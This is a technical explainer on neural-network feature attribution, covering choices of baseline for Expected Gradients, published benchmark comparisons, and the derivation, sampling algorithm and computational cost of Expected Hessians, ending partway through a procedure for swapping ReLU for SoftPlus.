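The standard errors are at most 0.02, so EG with training images was about level with a black baseline on two datasets and clearly worse on the MRI scans. The black baseline also scored higher on MRI, 0.39 to 0.35, on a second measure, which is how well the scores separate pixels inside the mask from those outside. A likely reason is that the area around the head is black in an MRI scan. IG from a black image gives those pixels no credit, while EG can give them some, because other patients' heads may cover the same positions.

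Restricting the background to healthy patients hardly helped, so the gain from counterfactuals seems to come from matching the individual patient. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals worked about as well as using one. Using the plain difference between the scan and its counterfactual as the explanation put 87% to 97% of the attribution outside the mask, so the generator alone does not account for the gain.

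These results measure agreement with the masks, but the classifier may use other parts of the scan. A check by Geiger and colleagues raises this possibility. They kept only the black-baseline scores inside the mask and replaced pixels in order of those scores. If the classifier depended mainly on the marked region, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not on any of the three datasets. The check is inconclusive because the replaced pixels may have disturbed the classifier in other ways. If the classifier does use tissue outside the mask, a faithful attribution would score worse on these measures.

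### Inputs with neutral predictions

Hentschel defines neutrality by the model's output rather than its input. For a regression model, the neutral prediction is the mean outcome, the best guess about a case before knowing anything about it. For a classifier, it is the logits that correspond to the overall class frequencies. Many inputs usually share the neutral prediction, so Hentschel averages IG over training examples and gives the most weight to those with predictions closest to neutral. A small correction to the weights then makes the weighted average prediction exactly neutral.

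One of Hentschel's examples has a simple exact solution. The model is f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, and both features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean output is 2, but the output at the mean input (0, 0) is only 1. IG gives x₁ the change in (x₁ − 1)² from the baseline to the input, and gives x₂ the change in x₂. At the input (3, 0), where the output is 4, the three approaches give these scores:

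| Baseline or background | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input (IG) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All data (EG) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral predictions | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

EG and the neutral background give attributions with the same total here, as they do whenever the model's mean prediction equals the mean outcome. They divide it differently because inputs in the neutral group, which have an output of 2, tend to have above-average x₂, with a mean of 0.44. An input with x₂ = 0 is therefore below that mean.

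Hentschel calls the difference between EG's scores and the neutral scores a bias that more data cannot remove, but it is a bias only for someone who wants the neutral comparison. Many people would expect x₂ to score zero in this example, as it does under EG, because it has exactly its average value and adds to the output independently of x₁.

The neutral background needs fewer baselines than EG for the same precision, because its scores vary less between baselines. In the example, the variance between baselines is 1.83, compared with 7 for EG, so EG needs nearly four times as many.

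A neutral background also has a drawback that Hentschel does not stress. The background depends on the model, so two models trained on the same data have different backgrounds, and linearity no longer holds across models. For instance, if two logits each have their own neutral background, subtracting one's scores from the other's may no longer explain the difference between the logits.

The choice mattered less in Hentschel's other examples. On house prices, where the model was nearly linear, all reasonable baselines gave broadly similar scores. On handwritten digits, the backgrounds made of real examples gave largely similar scores on average but different scores for individual predictions, while a black baseline gave sharply different scores. Analysts therefore have the most reason to try more than one background when they explain single predictions of a strongly nonlinear model.

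### Comparing two specific cases

EG with a broad background doesn't explain why two particular outputs differ. For example, banks have to explain why a loss forecast changed between February and May. Mei and Lin point out that EG with a broad background explains the gap between the May forecast and an average reference forecast. Explaining the change since February requires a background that contains only the February input, which turns EG into IG.

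In the earlier example with f = x₁·x₂ and eight background points, suppose the input was (1, 1) in February and is (2, 1) in May, so the output has risen from 1 to 2. Only x₁ has changed, and IG with the February input as its baseline attributes the whole increase to x₁. The EG scores for May are 0.75 for each feature, even though x₂ has not changed.

Subtracting the February scores from the May scores does not solve the problem. EG gives each feature a score of 0.25 at (1, 1), so both differences are 0.5. They add up to the correct increase of 1, but half of the credit goes to x₂, which did not change. Its score rises because it has more influence on the product when x₁ is larger.

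Mei and Lin say a broader background can be useful when several earlier runs would be plausible references, or when the first run is uncertain. They ask that the set of references have a clear economic meaning and that the bank document it.

### Paths through unrealistic inputs

Baselines from the training set are realistic, but most points between a baseline and the explained input are not. The midpoint between two patients' X-rays is an image of both chests superimposed, and the midpoint of a yes/no feature coded as 0 or 1 is 0.5, a value no patient has. A straight path from a black image arguably has a milder version of this problem, since its points are darker copies of one real photograph.

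This matters because EG takes its gradients at these points. Training fits the network to real examples and constrains its behaviour elsewhere only indirectly. Two networks could agree on every realistic input but differ in between, and so receive different EG scores for the same prediction. The completeness check cannot detect this, because the scores add up correctly whether or not the inputs along the path are realistic.

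Geiger and colleagues consider the harm this does in practice poorly understood, and expect it to be worst when disease changes normal tissue only slightly. Mei and Lin describe a case in loan portfolios where the path has no meaning, because the files for two runs can contain different loans and no sensible file lies halfway between them. They suggest using an ordinary Shapley value for such a block of data, as with balances sorted into brackets.

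### Paths that follow causes

A straight path also moves every feature independently of the others, even when some features cause others. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these effects when the user knows which features influence which. The method is abbreviated CIG, as is Hentschel's unrelated Canonical Integrated Gradients.

The causal method first trains a helper model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. Along the path, it splits each feature's movement into the part the helper model predicts and the remainder. The feature gets credit for the remainder, and its causes get credit for the predicted part.

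Suppose a model outputs x₂, and x₂ equals 2x₁ plus some independent variation. With a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), ordinary IG gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The causal method gives 2 to x₁, because x₁ = 1 accounts for 2 of the 3 units in x₂, and gives the remaining 1 to x₂. Both pairs of scores add up to 3.

Michiels and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Synthetic data with known causes.** They compared each method's ranking of the features with the true effect of changing each feature. For features that have no causes of their own, causal IG matched the true ranking almost perfectly, and ordinary IG fell well short.
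- **Simulated gene activity.** A network predicted how far each cell had developed. The causal methods were the best at finding the regulatory genes that drive the simulation.
- **Real immune cells treated with interferon.** Only an approximate causal graph was available. Causal IG's enrichment score for regulators that respond to the treatment was two to three times as large as those of ordinary IG and DeepSHAP. Those two methods did better at ranking the genes whose activity changed between treated and untreated cells.

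Causal EG, which uses many baselines, did worse than causal IG on the synthetic data when both used the same number of gradient evaluations. Ordinary EG can use one random point per baseline because the direction of a straight path is the same everywhere. The causal method has to use neighbouring points to estimate how the remainder changes, so it needs many points on each path. With a fixed number of evaluations, adding baselines leaves too few points on each path for this estimate.

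The comparison with ordinary IG is somewhat uneven because only the causal methods received the causal graph. Michiels and colleagues found that removing or reversing links in the graph made the results worse, while adding false links did little harm. Hidden common causes still distort the size of the scores.

The larger issue is that the method can give a score to a feature the model ignores, as it does in the example above, where x₁ gets a score of 2. Such a score is useful to a biologist looking for the gene that started a process, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the model uses. For this reason, Michiels and colleagues do not recommend the method for debugging models. The method also does not avoid unrealistic inputs, because it evaluates the model at the same points on the straight line as IG.

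### Tests against integrated gradients

Erion and colleagues compared EG with IG on synthetic data with 60 correlated features, split into 900 training and 100 test examples. Their benchmark ranks the features by score, hides some of them, and measures the effect on the model. It has 18 metrics, one for each combination of three settings: whether to keep or remove the top-ranked features, whether to rank by positive, negative or absolute score, and whether to replace hidden values with means, resampled values or imputed values.

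EG scored better than IG on 17 of the 18 metrics, and IG scored better on the other, by 0.920 to 0.919. The margins were small, and the largest relative gap was 0.880 against 0.822. On the metric that keeps the features with the most positive scores and fills in the rest with means, EG scored 3.731, IG 3.667 and plain gradients only 0.096, so averaging along a path mattered far more than the choice between the two path methods.

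Erion and colleagues report p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ for EG's lead, which is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin (19/2¹⁸). The p-value greatly overstates the evidence because the 18 metrics are not independent. They use the same data and attributions, so a method that wins when masked features are replaced with their means will probably also win when they are replaced with imputed values.

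The result also depends on IG's baseline, which the benchmark table omits. For a truly linear model, exact EG equals IG with the mean input as its baseline, so EG can beat IG there only if IG uses a different baseline or sampling error affects the result. If EG beat IG with a zero baseline, that would show that the mean is a better baseline for that benchmark, not that averaging over many baselines helps.

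The training experiments in the same article show that penalising EG scores during training works better than penalising plain gradients. They leave out IG because it was too slow, so they also do not show whether EG is better than IG.

The main argument for using EG on images is that integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* has a demonstration, using a network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), where readers can choose the baseline's colour and see pixels of that colour lose their credit. Using training images as baselines avoids this problem because they have many different colours at each position. The demonstration shows a flaw in constant baselines, but it does not measure whether the EG scores are accurate.

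The article also tests the baselines numerically on 1,000 correctly classified images. The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with mean values or a blurred version and tracks how quickly the score for the correct class falls. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred the pixels, which suggests that baselines do better in such tests when they resemble the replacement values. In a second test, which covered a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed alike and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of a photograph.

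Janizek and colleagues compared four kinds of baseline in their article on Hessians. Averaging over many baselines worked better than using a single one, and baselines from the training data worked better than ones drawn from a uniform distribution. This agrees with the general argument for EG, though the same group developed the method.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, offer a more independent comparison. Hiding pixels creates images unlike the training data, which may itself lower accuracy. An earlier test, ROAR, addressed this by removing the top-ranked pixels and retraining the network. Many attribution methods did no better than random on this test. Cai and colleagues trace that result partly to pixels with strongly negative scores, which stay in the image and can still reveal the object.

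They therefore keep the top-ranked pixels, hide the rest, and retrain only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training images. A better attribution should preserve more accuracy. They tested two networks on ImageNet: ResNet50, a convolutional network, and SwinT, a transformer. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over five repetitions:

| Method | ResNet50, half kept | ResNet50, 10% kept | SwinT, half kept | SwinT, 10% kept |
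|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 38.1 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 8.0 |
| IG | 50.1 | 24.7 | 52.0 | 9.9 |
| EG | 49.0 | 22.1 | 65.3 | 19.4 |
| IG with noise along the path | 56.1 | 35.6 | 68.5 | 42.9 |

On ResNet50, IG was slightly ahead of EG, though the test may favour IG a little because it fills the hidden pixels with IG's baseline value. On SwinT, EG was far ahead. Cai and colleagues also tested removing the half of the pixels with the largest absolute scores, where lower accuracy is better. SwinT's accuracy was 42.9% with EG, 45.4% with a random ranking and 48.0% with IG, so IG was worse than chance at finding the pixels that mattered.

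Cai and colleagues suggest two explanations for IG's failure. The output may stay flat along most of the path, so that uninformative gradients dominate the average, or the effects of features may cancel along a single straight line. Their example is f = (x₁ − x₂)² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point on the path, so both slopes are zero and IG gives each feature zero.

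Averaging over other baselines can reveal the dependence. With a background of (0, 1) and (1, 0), the mean background output is 1, and the output for the input being explained is 0. IG from (0, 1) gives −1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while IG from (1, 0) gives 0 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. EG averages these attributions, so each feature gets −0.5.

IG with noise, in the last row of the table, beat EG on both networks, even though it keeps a single baseline and only shifts the points along the path at random. So on SwinT, much of EG's advantage over IG may come from using points off the single straight line rather than from using real images as baselines.

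## Computing Expected Hessians

Expected Hessians (EH) splits each feature's Expected Gradients (EG) score into d parts, one for each feature, including the feature itself. The parts form a d-by-d matrix, with the parts of feature i's score in row i. The derivation starts with a single baseline, where the method is called Integrated Hessians (IH), and then averages over baselines.

### Applying integrated gradients to its own output

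For a fixed baseline x′, the integrated gradients (IG) score of feature i changes with the input x, so it is a function of x:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The IH score Γᵢⱼ is the IG score of feature j when φᵢ takes the place of f:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ ( x′ + β(x − x′) ) dβ

The number β is the position on the path in this second step. For f = x₁·x₂ with a zero baseline, φ₁ is x₁x₂/2. IG again splits the product evenly between the two features, so Γ₁₁ and Γ₁₂ are both x₁x₂/4. At x = (3, 4), all four entries of the matrix are 3.

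For a general f, we first need the derivative of φᵢ. At a point y, and for two different features i and j, it is

∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ(y) = (yᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + α(y − x′) ) dα

The factor α comes from the chain rule. Raising yⱼ by one unit moves the point x′ + α(y − x′) by α units, so the slope there changes by α times the second derivative.

The second step evaluates this derivative at y = x′ + β(x − x′). The distance yᵢ − x′ᵢ is then β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which supplies the factor β. The point inside the integral becomes x′ + αβ(x − x′), because it lies a fraction α of the way to a point that is itself a fraction β of the way to x. Putting these together gives the off-diagonal entries:

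Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) dα dβ

The diagonal entries have an extra term because xᵢ appears twice in φᵢ, once in the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ and once inside the slope. The product rule therefore gives two terms, one for each appearance:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) dα dβ

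For f = x₁² with a zero baseline, the first-derivative and second-derivative terms each contribute x₁²/2, which add up to the whole output. For a linear model, the second derivatives are zero, so the entire matrix comes from the first-derivative term.

The article by Janizek and colleagues has two small misprints here. Its diagonal formula has ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ where it should have ∂xᵢ², and one line of the derivation has minus signs where the path should have plus signs. The off-diagonal formula is correct.

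The derivation moves a derivative inside an integral, which is valid if f has continuous first and second derivatives. Networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, SoftPlus or GELU meet this condition. ReLU networks violate it, and their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so each ReLU must first be replaced with a smooth activation.

### Averaging over baselines

EH is the average of the IH matrix over baselines from the background distribution D. As with EG, one expectation can cover all the random choices. For two different features,

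EHᵢⱼ(x) = E over x′∼D, α, β∼U(0,1) of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) ]

and for a feature with itself,

EHᵢᵢ(x) = E over x′∼D, α, β∼U(0,1) of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) ]

With a single baseline, row i consists of the IG scores for the function φᵢ. By the completeness of IG, these scores sum to φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′). The second term is zero, because at x = x′ the distance in front of the integral is zero. Row i therefore sums to φᵢ(x), and averaging over baselines gives

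Σⱼ EHᵢⱼ(x) = EGᵢ(x)

Adding up the rows gives the sum of the whole matrix:

Σᵢ Σⱼ EHᵢⱼ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

Janizek and colleagues call the single-baseline version of this second equation "interaction completeness." The matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth f, so its columns also sum to the EG scores.

The eight-point background from the EG example illustrates the average, again with f = x₁·x₂ and the input (2, 1). The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and αβ averages ¼, so the off-diagonal entry for a baseline x′ is (2 − x′₁)(1 − x′₂)/4. Because f has no squared terms, only the first-derivative term contributes to the diagonal.

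| Baseline | Copies | x₁ with itself | x₂ with itself | x₁ with x₂ | Sum of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean of all eight | | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.5 |

The score of x₁ with x₂ appears twice in each matrix, so it counts twice in the sum. Each row of the mean matrix sums to 0.125 + 0.625 = 0.75, the EG score of that row's feature. The whole matrix sums to 1.5, which equals the output of 2 minus the mean background output of 0.5.

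Linearity and implementation invariance also carry over from IG. With one baseline, a feature whose value equals its baseline value has only zeros in its row and column. EH guarantees these zeros only if the feature has the same value in every background example as in the input.

Janizek and colleagues list one property that is too strong. They state that if a model treats two features identically, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then they interact equally with every feature. This fails when the feature they interact with is one of the pair. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, x₁ has an interaction score of 1 with itself and 0 with x₂.

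### One random position is enough

The formulas use α and β only through their product, z = αβ, so a draw needs a baseline and a single number z. But z is not uniform. For a given α, the product is below z for certain if α ≤ z, and with probability z/α otherwise. Averaging over α gives

P(αβ ≤ z) = z + ∫ from z to 1 of (z/α) dα = z − z ln z

The density is the derivative of this, −ln z, which is highest near zero, so most draws fall close to the baseline. Half of them have z below 0.19, and only 15% have z above 0.5.

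With a single baseline, this turns the double integral into an ordinary one:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ (−z ln z) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + z(x − x′) ) dz

The weight −z ln z is zero at both ends of the path and largest at z = 1/e, or about 0.37. Second derivatives evaluated near the explained input therefore have little influence on the off-diagonal entries.

The single integral also saves work when computing IH. Janizek and colleagues approximate the double integral on a grid of values for α and β. A 15-by-15 grid takes 225 Hessians at no more than 120 different points, because swapping α and β gives the same product. With the single integral, every Hessian can be at a different point.

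Drawing z uniformly is an easy mistake to make, especially since the article writes αβ ∼ U(0,1) × U(0,1), which can look like a uniform distribution for the product. To see what goes wrong, take one baseline and add up the contributions to row i at a given z. By the chain rule, the sum is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × d/dz [ z × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + z(x − x′) ) ]

If z is uniform, this integrates to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope at the explained input alone, so the row has the saturation problem that IG was designed to avoid. With the density −ln z, integration by parts gives (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average slope along the path, which is the IG score. For f = x₁·x₂ with a zero baseline, uniform draws make every entry twice as large as it should be. Multiplying each uniform draw's contribution by −ln z corrects this.

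### The algorithm

1. Choose the output f to explain, the background and the number of draws k. Set up a d-by-d matrix of running totals, all zero.
2. Pick a baseline x′ at random from the background. Draw two independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and multiply them to get z.
3. Form the point p = x′ + z(x − x′).
4. Compute the gradient and the Hessian of f at p.
5. For every pair i and j, add z × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(p) to the total for that pair, including the pairs with i = j.
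6. For every feature i, also add (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(p) to its diagonal total.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are k draws, with a new baseline and a new z each time.
8. Divide every total by k.

In the eight-point example, suppose a draw has the baseline (−1, −1), α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, so z = 0.2. The point p is the same as in the EG draw with this baseline and α = 0.2, so the diagonal contributions are again −1.8 and −0.8. The distances are 3 and 2, so the off-diagonal contribution is 0.2 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 1.2. These rows sum to −0.6 and 0.4, while the exact rows for this baseline sum to 0 and 1. The row sums equal the EG scores only on average, so separate estimates of EH and EG will disagree slightly.

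One could instead estimate the off-diagonal entries and EG separately, and fill in the diagonal by subtraction. Each row would then sum to its feature's EG estimate by construction, so comparing the row sums with the EG estimates would no longer reveal errors in the off-diagonal entries.

The estimator printed in the article cannot be copied directly into code. It places the differences (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) outside the sum over draws, as if all draws had the same baseline. With one baseline, it converges to IH for whichever baseline was drawn, so the off-diagonal entry in the example could be 1.5 or 0 instead of 0.625. Redrawing the baseline only inside the Hessian, with the average differences of 2 and 1 left outside the sum, also gives the wrong result, 2 × 1 × ¼ = 0.5. The differences have to be inside the sum, multiplied by the Hessian from the same draw. The printed estimator also leaves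 out the first-derivative term for the diagonal.

As with EG, the derivatives must be with respect to p. Differentiating with respect to x instead multiplies the gradient by z and the Hessian by z².

PyPI's *Path Explain* describes a TensorFlow 2 package by Janizek and colleagues. The package's example for tabular data passes the training set as the baseline, uses 200 samples, and sets `use_expectation=True` to get Expected Hessians. Setting it to `False` gives Integrated Hessians.

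### How software computes the Hessian

Machine-learning libraries compute exact derivatives by breaking a function into elementary operations and applying the chain rule to each one. In reverse mode, or backpropagation, the program works from the output back to the inputs and gets all d slopes in one pass. In forward mode, it starts with an input direction v and computes how fast each intermediate result changes as the input moves in that direction.

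Combining the two modes gives second derivatives. The gradient is a function with d inputs and d outputs. Applying forward mode to it gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along v. This rate is the Hessian multiplied by v, called a Hessian-vector product. If v is 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature, the product is row i of the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian therefore takes d products.

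In PyTorch, torch.func.hessian applies forward-mode differentiation to a reverse-mode gradient. PyTorch's *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more* shows how to compute Hessians for a batch of points with vmap, which suits EH because each draw needs a Hessian at a different point. If forward mode does not support one of the network's operations, one can apply reverse mode twice instead, which usually uses more memory.

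Computing the rows in parallel saves a lot of time. In an example from the documentation for JAX, a library for numerical computing, one Hessian-vector product for a simple function with 1,200 inputs took 3.1 milliseconds. Building the full Hessian and multiplying it by a vector took 38.2 milliseconds, only about 12 times as long, even though the Hessian has 1,200 rows. The function is tiny, so fixed overheads probably make up much of the time for a single product. A large network that already keeps the processor busy would gain less.

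### Time and memory

The computation needed for one Hessian-vector product increases with d only if the network itself grows. According to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), one product takes about 12 times as much computation as evaluating f, and reverse mode has to keep the intermediate results in memory until it has used them.

A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed Hessian-vector products and measured their memory use for an image network and two transformers on an Nvidia A100. A product typically took two to four times as long as a gradient and needed two to three times as much memory, although it took longer than that for the two transformers in PyTorch. These ratios are only a rough guide for EH, because the benchmark differentiated with respect to the networks' weights, while EH differentiates with respect to the inputs.

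EH with k draws needs k·d products, compared with k gradients for EG. Janizek and colleagues count on the order of k·d² passes for IH, which is more than necessary because one pass gives a whole row of the Hessian. For 13 features and 200 draws, EH needs 2,600 products. If each product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and they run one after another, EH takes 26 to 52 times as long as EG.

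Memory becomes the tighter limit as d grows, because the Hessian has d² entries. The table assumes four bytes per entry and 200 draws:

| Input | d | Entries in one Hessian | Memory for one Hessian | Products for 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease data | 13 | 169 | under 1 kB | 2,600 |
| Drug pairs and cancer cells | 1,235 | 1.5 million | 6 MB | 247,000 |
| 128 tokens with 768 coordinates each | 98,304 | 9.7 billion | 39 GB | 20 million |
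| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 22.7 billion | 91 GB | 30 million |

The first two rows are datasets that Janizek and colleagues used, and the third is the input size of DistilBERT, the language model in their text examples. The package's DistilBERT example uses a batch size of 32 for attributions but 1 for interactions because the Hessian is so large. *SmoothHess* (2023), which proposes a different way to measure interactions, describes the d² scaling as a problem for all methods of this kind.

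Heuristic interaction methods that test each pair of features separately need at least d² evaluations of the network, where d is the number of features. In their preprint, Janizek and colleagues timed Integrated Hessians (IH) with 5, 50 and 500 features. IH was slower than existing methods when there were few features but became more practical as the number grew, which they attribute to the ease of computing Hessians in parallel on a graphics processor.

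Often the whole matrix isn't needed. One product per draw gives a single feature's entire row, which shows what that feature interacts with. For example, a doctor who wants to know which measurements change the effect of a patient's age needs 200 products for 200 draws, however many measurements there are.

Grouping features also reduces the computation. Janizek and colleagues sum the entries over embedding coordinates to get one score for each pair of words, which can be done without building the large matrix. For each draw, let v contain the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ for one word's coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Multiply the Hessian by v, multiply each entry of the result by z and by that coordinate's own difference, and sum the entries within each word to get the first word's interactions with all words at once. Then add the first-derivative terms for that word's own coordinates to its diagonal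 entry. A text of 128 tokens needs 128 products per draw instead of 98,304, and the result is a 128-by-128 matrix with the same total. The same approach works for a photograph divided into patches.

### One shared baseline or two independent ones

Janizek and colleagues describe EH as EG applied to itself, but their formula differs slightly because it uses the same baseline x′ in both steps and averages only at the end. Applying EG to itself literally would mean averaging over baselines to get the EG score, then explaining that score as a new function with a fresh set of baselines.

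The two versions give different matrices for f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 1) with the eight-point background. Both features average zero in that background and their product averages 0.5, so the EG score of either feature at any input y is (y₁y₂ − 0.5)/2. When we apply EG to this score function, the constant has no effect and the rest is half the original product, so each feature gets half its original EG score of 0.75.

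| Version | Each diagonal entry | Each off-diagonal entry | Row sum | Sum of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Independent baselines | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Both matrices are complete, so their sums do not show which version a program computes. With independent baselines, row i sums to EGᵢ(x) minus the average of EGᵢ over the background. That average is always zero because it includes every pair of background examples in both directions, and reversing a straight path changes the sign of an IG score. The independent version is also symmetric for a smooth f, since any asymmetry from one ordered pair of baselines cancels with the asymmetry from the reversed pair.

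The difference in this example comes from the correlation between the features. If the average product of the two features were 0 instead of 0.5, every entry would be 0.5 in both versions. For other functions, the versions can differ even when the background features are independent. For example, if f = x₁²·x₂, the input is (0, 1), and the background features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the off-diagonal entry is −0.28 with a shared baseline and −0.11 with independent baselines.

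The shared version is the better default. Its off-diagonal entries are directly related to the joint effect of changing both features. For the product, moving both features together changes the output by (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂) beyond their separate effects. This averages 2.5 over the eight baselines, and the two off-diagonal entries sum to half of it, 1.25. In the independent version, they sum to 0.75, which has no such relation to the joint effect. The independent version also evaluates the network at mixtures of the input and two different background examples, which may be even less realistic than points on a line between the input and one example.

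Calling an EG routine on the output of another EG routine computes the independent version of EH, unless the code passes the same baseline to both calls. The product example is a quick test for this, because the two versions give 0.625 and 0.375.

### Interactions among three or more features

A matrix of pairs cannot always distinguish a three-way interaction from a combination of simpler effects. Consider these two functions at the input (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline:

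- f = x₁x₂x₃
- f = (4/9)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (1/9)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Only the product x₁x₂x₃ contains a three-way interaction, but IH gives both functions the same matrix, with 1/9 in all nine entries.

Janizek and colleagues mention that IG could be applied repeatedly to its own output to reach higher orders, but they do not pursue the idea. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) develops it for a single baseline. It treats IG for feature i as an operator Aᵢ, which turns one function into another. Applying two operators, AᵢAⱼf, gives the IH matrix. Applying three, AᵢAⱼAₖf, gives a score for each triple of features, and summing these scores over one of the three positions recovers the IH matrix. In the example, the triple of three different features gets 1/27 for the product and 0 for the other function.

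Butler and colleagues tested this calculation on 500 noisy observations of the function 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈. They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, and the third-order scores recovered the expected interactions. This confirms that the calculation works on a smooth function with eight features, but it provides little evidence about large networks.

Averaging over baselines works for triples as it does for pairs. Each draw would need one shared baseline and a position w equal to the product of three uniform numbers, which has density (ln w)²/2. For three different features, each draw contributes w² times the product of the three distances and the third derivative. With 500 features, each prediction has 125 million scores, which are also harder to interpret. Butler and colleagues note that the difference between the scores for (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) has no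 obvious meaning, and suggest adding such scores together for plots. Even for the pure product x₁x₂x₃ with a zero baseline, the six entries with three different features contain only 6/27 of the output, or about 22%, and the rest is in entries that repeat a feature.

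## Preparing networks that use ReLU

Expected Hessians (EH) finds no interactions in many common networks, however strongly the features interact, because these networks use the ReLU activation. Expected Gradients (EG) works on these networks as they are, but EH needs a smooth copy of the network.

### Why the interactions disappear

A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network's output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the kinks where pieces meet. These jumps are not a problem for EG, because a path normally crosses the kinks only at isolated points. The Hessian, however, is zero on every piece and does not exist at the kinks.

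A ReLU network has curvature only at its kinks, where the input to a ReLU is zero. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero with an area of 1. A random sample has no chance of landing on the spike, so the Hessians average to zero however many are sampled.

For f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), raising either feature alone from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both gives 1, so the whole output comes from changing the two together. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, the output is 0 for the first half and then rises to 1. Integrated gradients (IG) correctly gives each feature ½.

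This function also has Integrated Hessians (IH) scores. Where x₁ + x₂ is above 1, the IG score of x₁ is x₁ × (1 − 1/(x₁ + x₂)), which is smooth. Applying IG to that score gives 0.327 for x₁ with itself and 0.173 for x₁ with x₂. The EH algorithm, run on the ReLU function with this one baseline, converges to 0.153 and 0 instead. It fails because its formula moves a derivative inside an integral, which is not valid across a kink. Its matrix sums to 0.31 instead of the 1 that completeness requires, and more draws do not correct this.

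The Hessian of a ReLU network can have non-zero off-diagonal entries and still miss interactions. *SmoothHess* points out that the probabilities of a ReLU classifier have second derivatives because the final conversion from logits is smooth. A Hessian of the probability therefore shows the curvature of that conversion but misses the curvature of the ReLUs. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) adds that using ReLU does not by itself make every operation in a network locally linear. Attention layers, for example, multiply activations together. The Hessian of a transformer with ReLU units would therefore look plausible but omit some of the interactions.

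### Swapping ReLU for SoftPlus

Janizek and colleagues solve the problem by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth function of similar shape:

SoftPlus(u) = (1/b) × log(1 + exp(b·u))

The slope of SoftPlus rises gradually from 0 to 1 around u = 0, and its second derivative is a bump with height b/4 and area 1. As the sharpness b grows, the bump becomes taller and narrower, and SoftPlus approaches ReLU. SoftPlus is always above ReLU, and the gap is largest at u = 0, where it is 0.69/b.

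The formula in their article has the wrong sign in exp(−b·u), which gives the mirror image of the function. The error is easy to miss in code because flipping the sign only subtracts u from the unit's output, which leaves the second derivative unchanged. In a network with one hidden layer, the off-diagonal entries would therefore still be correct even though the predictions would be wrong.

The full procedure is:

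1. Copy the trained network, keep all its weights, and set it to prediction mode. It needs no retraining.
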